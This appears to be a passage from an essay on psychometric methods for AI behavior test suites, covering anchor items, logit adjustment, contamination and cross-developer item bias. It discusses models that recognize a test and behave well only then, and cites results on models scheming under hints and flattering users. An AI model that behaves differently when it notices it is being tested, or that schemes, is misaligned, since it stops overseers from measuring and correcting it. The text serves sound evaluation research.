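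Suppose the old model showed the behavior in 50% of rollouts on the old suite, and the new model shows it in 45% on the new suite. The developer then runs the old model on the new suite and gets 62%, so the new scenarios elicit the behavior more readily. The shift is 0.49 on the logit scale. Subtracting it from the new model's logit gives an estimate of 33% on the old suite, an improvement of 17 percentage points rather than 5.

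The calculation assumes that the new scenarios are easier for both models by the same amount, which is only roughly true. *EVA-Bench* reports that some scenarios were especially hard for particular models, and that this effect accounted for 4% to 18% of the variance in scores. With only two or three anchors, one such scenario could distort the comparison. Using 20 or more anchors from different families reduces the risk, and the developer can look for anchors whose scores shift differently from the rest. Models can answer different subsets of the scenarios, as long as the subsets share anchors.

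The developer should keep the old model's transcripts on the anchors, so that a new judge can score them even if the model is no longer available. Rescoring them separates changes in the judge from changes in the models, though it can't show how the old model would have responded to a new simulated user. A model behind a company's interface may also change without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe checks that compare a model's current answers with its earlier ones to see whether it is still the same model. Gupta and colleagues recommend always publishing Bloom results with their seed configuration, because the test can't be repeated without it.

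An anchor becomes less useful if its text gets into training data, as may have happened with the mathematics questions behind GSM-Symbolic. Keeping anchors private helps, but each time a developer runs one on another company's model, that company receives the text. A better solution is to use a family of items that produce similar results, so that any new sibling can replace the old anchor. The developer can run both the old anchor and new siblings on each new model. If the model behaves well on the old anchor and badly on the siblings, the old text was probably in its training data.

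A model may also recognize an anchor as a test without having seen it before. This is the hardest obstacle, because a model that behaves well whenever it notices a test will show the same falling rates as a model that has improved. The person-fit check that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried can catch a model that is cautious on only some items, but it cannot distinguish a model that is cautious throughout from a strict one. They suggest comparing the model's ability with its earlier estimates. This works when the model should not have changed, but not for a new model, where a real improvement would produce the same shift.

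The most useful response is to treat resemblance to a test as a radical. The developer writes sibling items that present the same opportunity for bad behavior with more or less realistic detail, then checks whether the elicitation rate rises as models remark less often that they are in a test. The revision of Petri's instructions came close to such a trial. Most rates of bad behavior hardly changed, which is reassuring about those behaviors in those models, although a model might recognize a test without mentioning it.

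### Checking features across developers

The last practice is to test whether a feature has the same effect on models from different companies. Psychometricians call a difference of this kind differential item functioning. Ruan and colleagues found that Qwen models schemed in nearly all scenarios after a light hint, whereas OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini reached similarly high rates only after detailed hints. A suite that always gave light hints would make the OpenAI models look far safer than the Qwen models, while one with detailed hints would show little difference.

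Exam testers compare people from two groups who have the same ability, but developers of AI tests have trouble finding such matches. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* avoids this method because changing the language affects a model's performance as a whole. Comparing models from different companies raises the same problem. If one company's models flatter users ten percentage points more often in every scenario, they may have a stronger tendency to flatter, or the whole suite may work differently for them.

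Scores can be compared across groups only if each item has the same relationship to the underlying trait in every group, a condition that *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls measurement invariance. Developers can't get around this requirement by asking models about their own tendencies. Contreras gave 25 models a questionnaire about behaviors such as excessive refusals, and the models' answers correlated at only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of their behavior.

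The developer can test whether a feature changes the rate by the same amount for different models. Suppose model A agrees with 20% of calm users' mistakes and 50% of upset users' mistakes, while model B agrees with 20% and 25%. The models agree equally often with calm users' mistakes, so the difference must come from how they respond to upset users. The developer can make this comparison without knowing either model's overall tendency, as long as they use enough siblings that one odd scenario can't cause the gap.

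A suite builder needs several models from each company to show that a difference is between companies and not just between two models. The small number of AI models is most limiting here, since reruns do not add test-takers. Contreras gave each item to each model 30 times and weighted the answers so that each model counted once. He then repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one company's models each time. Nearly all the results held, but one of his five factors, verbosity, changed substantially when he left out OpenAI's four models. A suite builder can use the same procedure to check whether a feature's apparent effect depends on a single company.

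System prompts can create additional test-takers, at least for some purposes. With their graded prompts, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues turned 12 models into 96 versions, including the 12 unprompted models. These versions help show how sharply a scenario separates weak tendencies from strong ones. They do not replace models from more companies, because all eight versions of a model share the same training. The prompts may also fail with some models. The correlation between requested and measured introversion was 0.96 for one model and 0.12 for another.

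Testing many features produces false alarms. Four companies form six pairs, so testing ten features takes 60 comparisons, and about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The developer can check each suspected difference on fresh siblings, as with an uneven family.

The simulated user and the judge need the same check because they also come from particular companies. Contreras did not let any judge rate models from the company that made it. For the simulated user, the suite's developer can run part of the suite using two models from different companies in that role and see whether the ranking of the tested models changes.

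If a difference holds up, an average over the whole suite compares the models poorly. With equal numbers of calm and upset users, model A would have a rate of 35% and model B 23%, but a suite with fewer upset users would narrow the gap. The developer should report the rates for calm and upset users separately, so that readers can weight them by the mix of users they expect.
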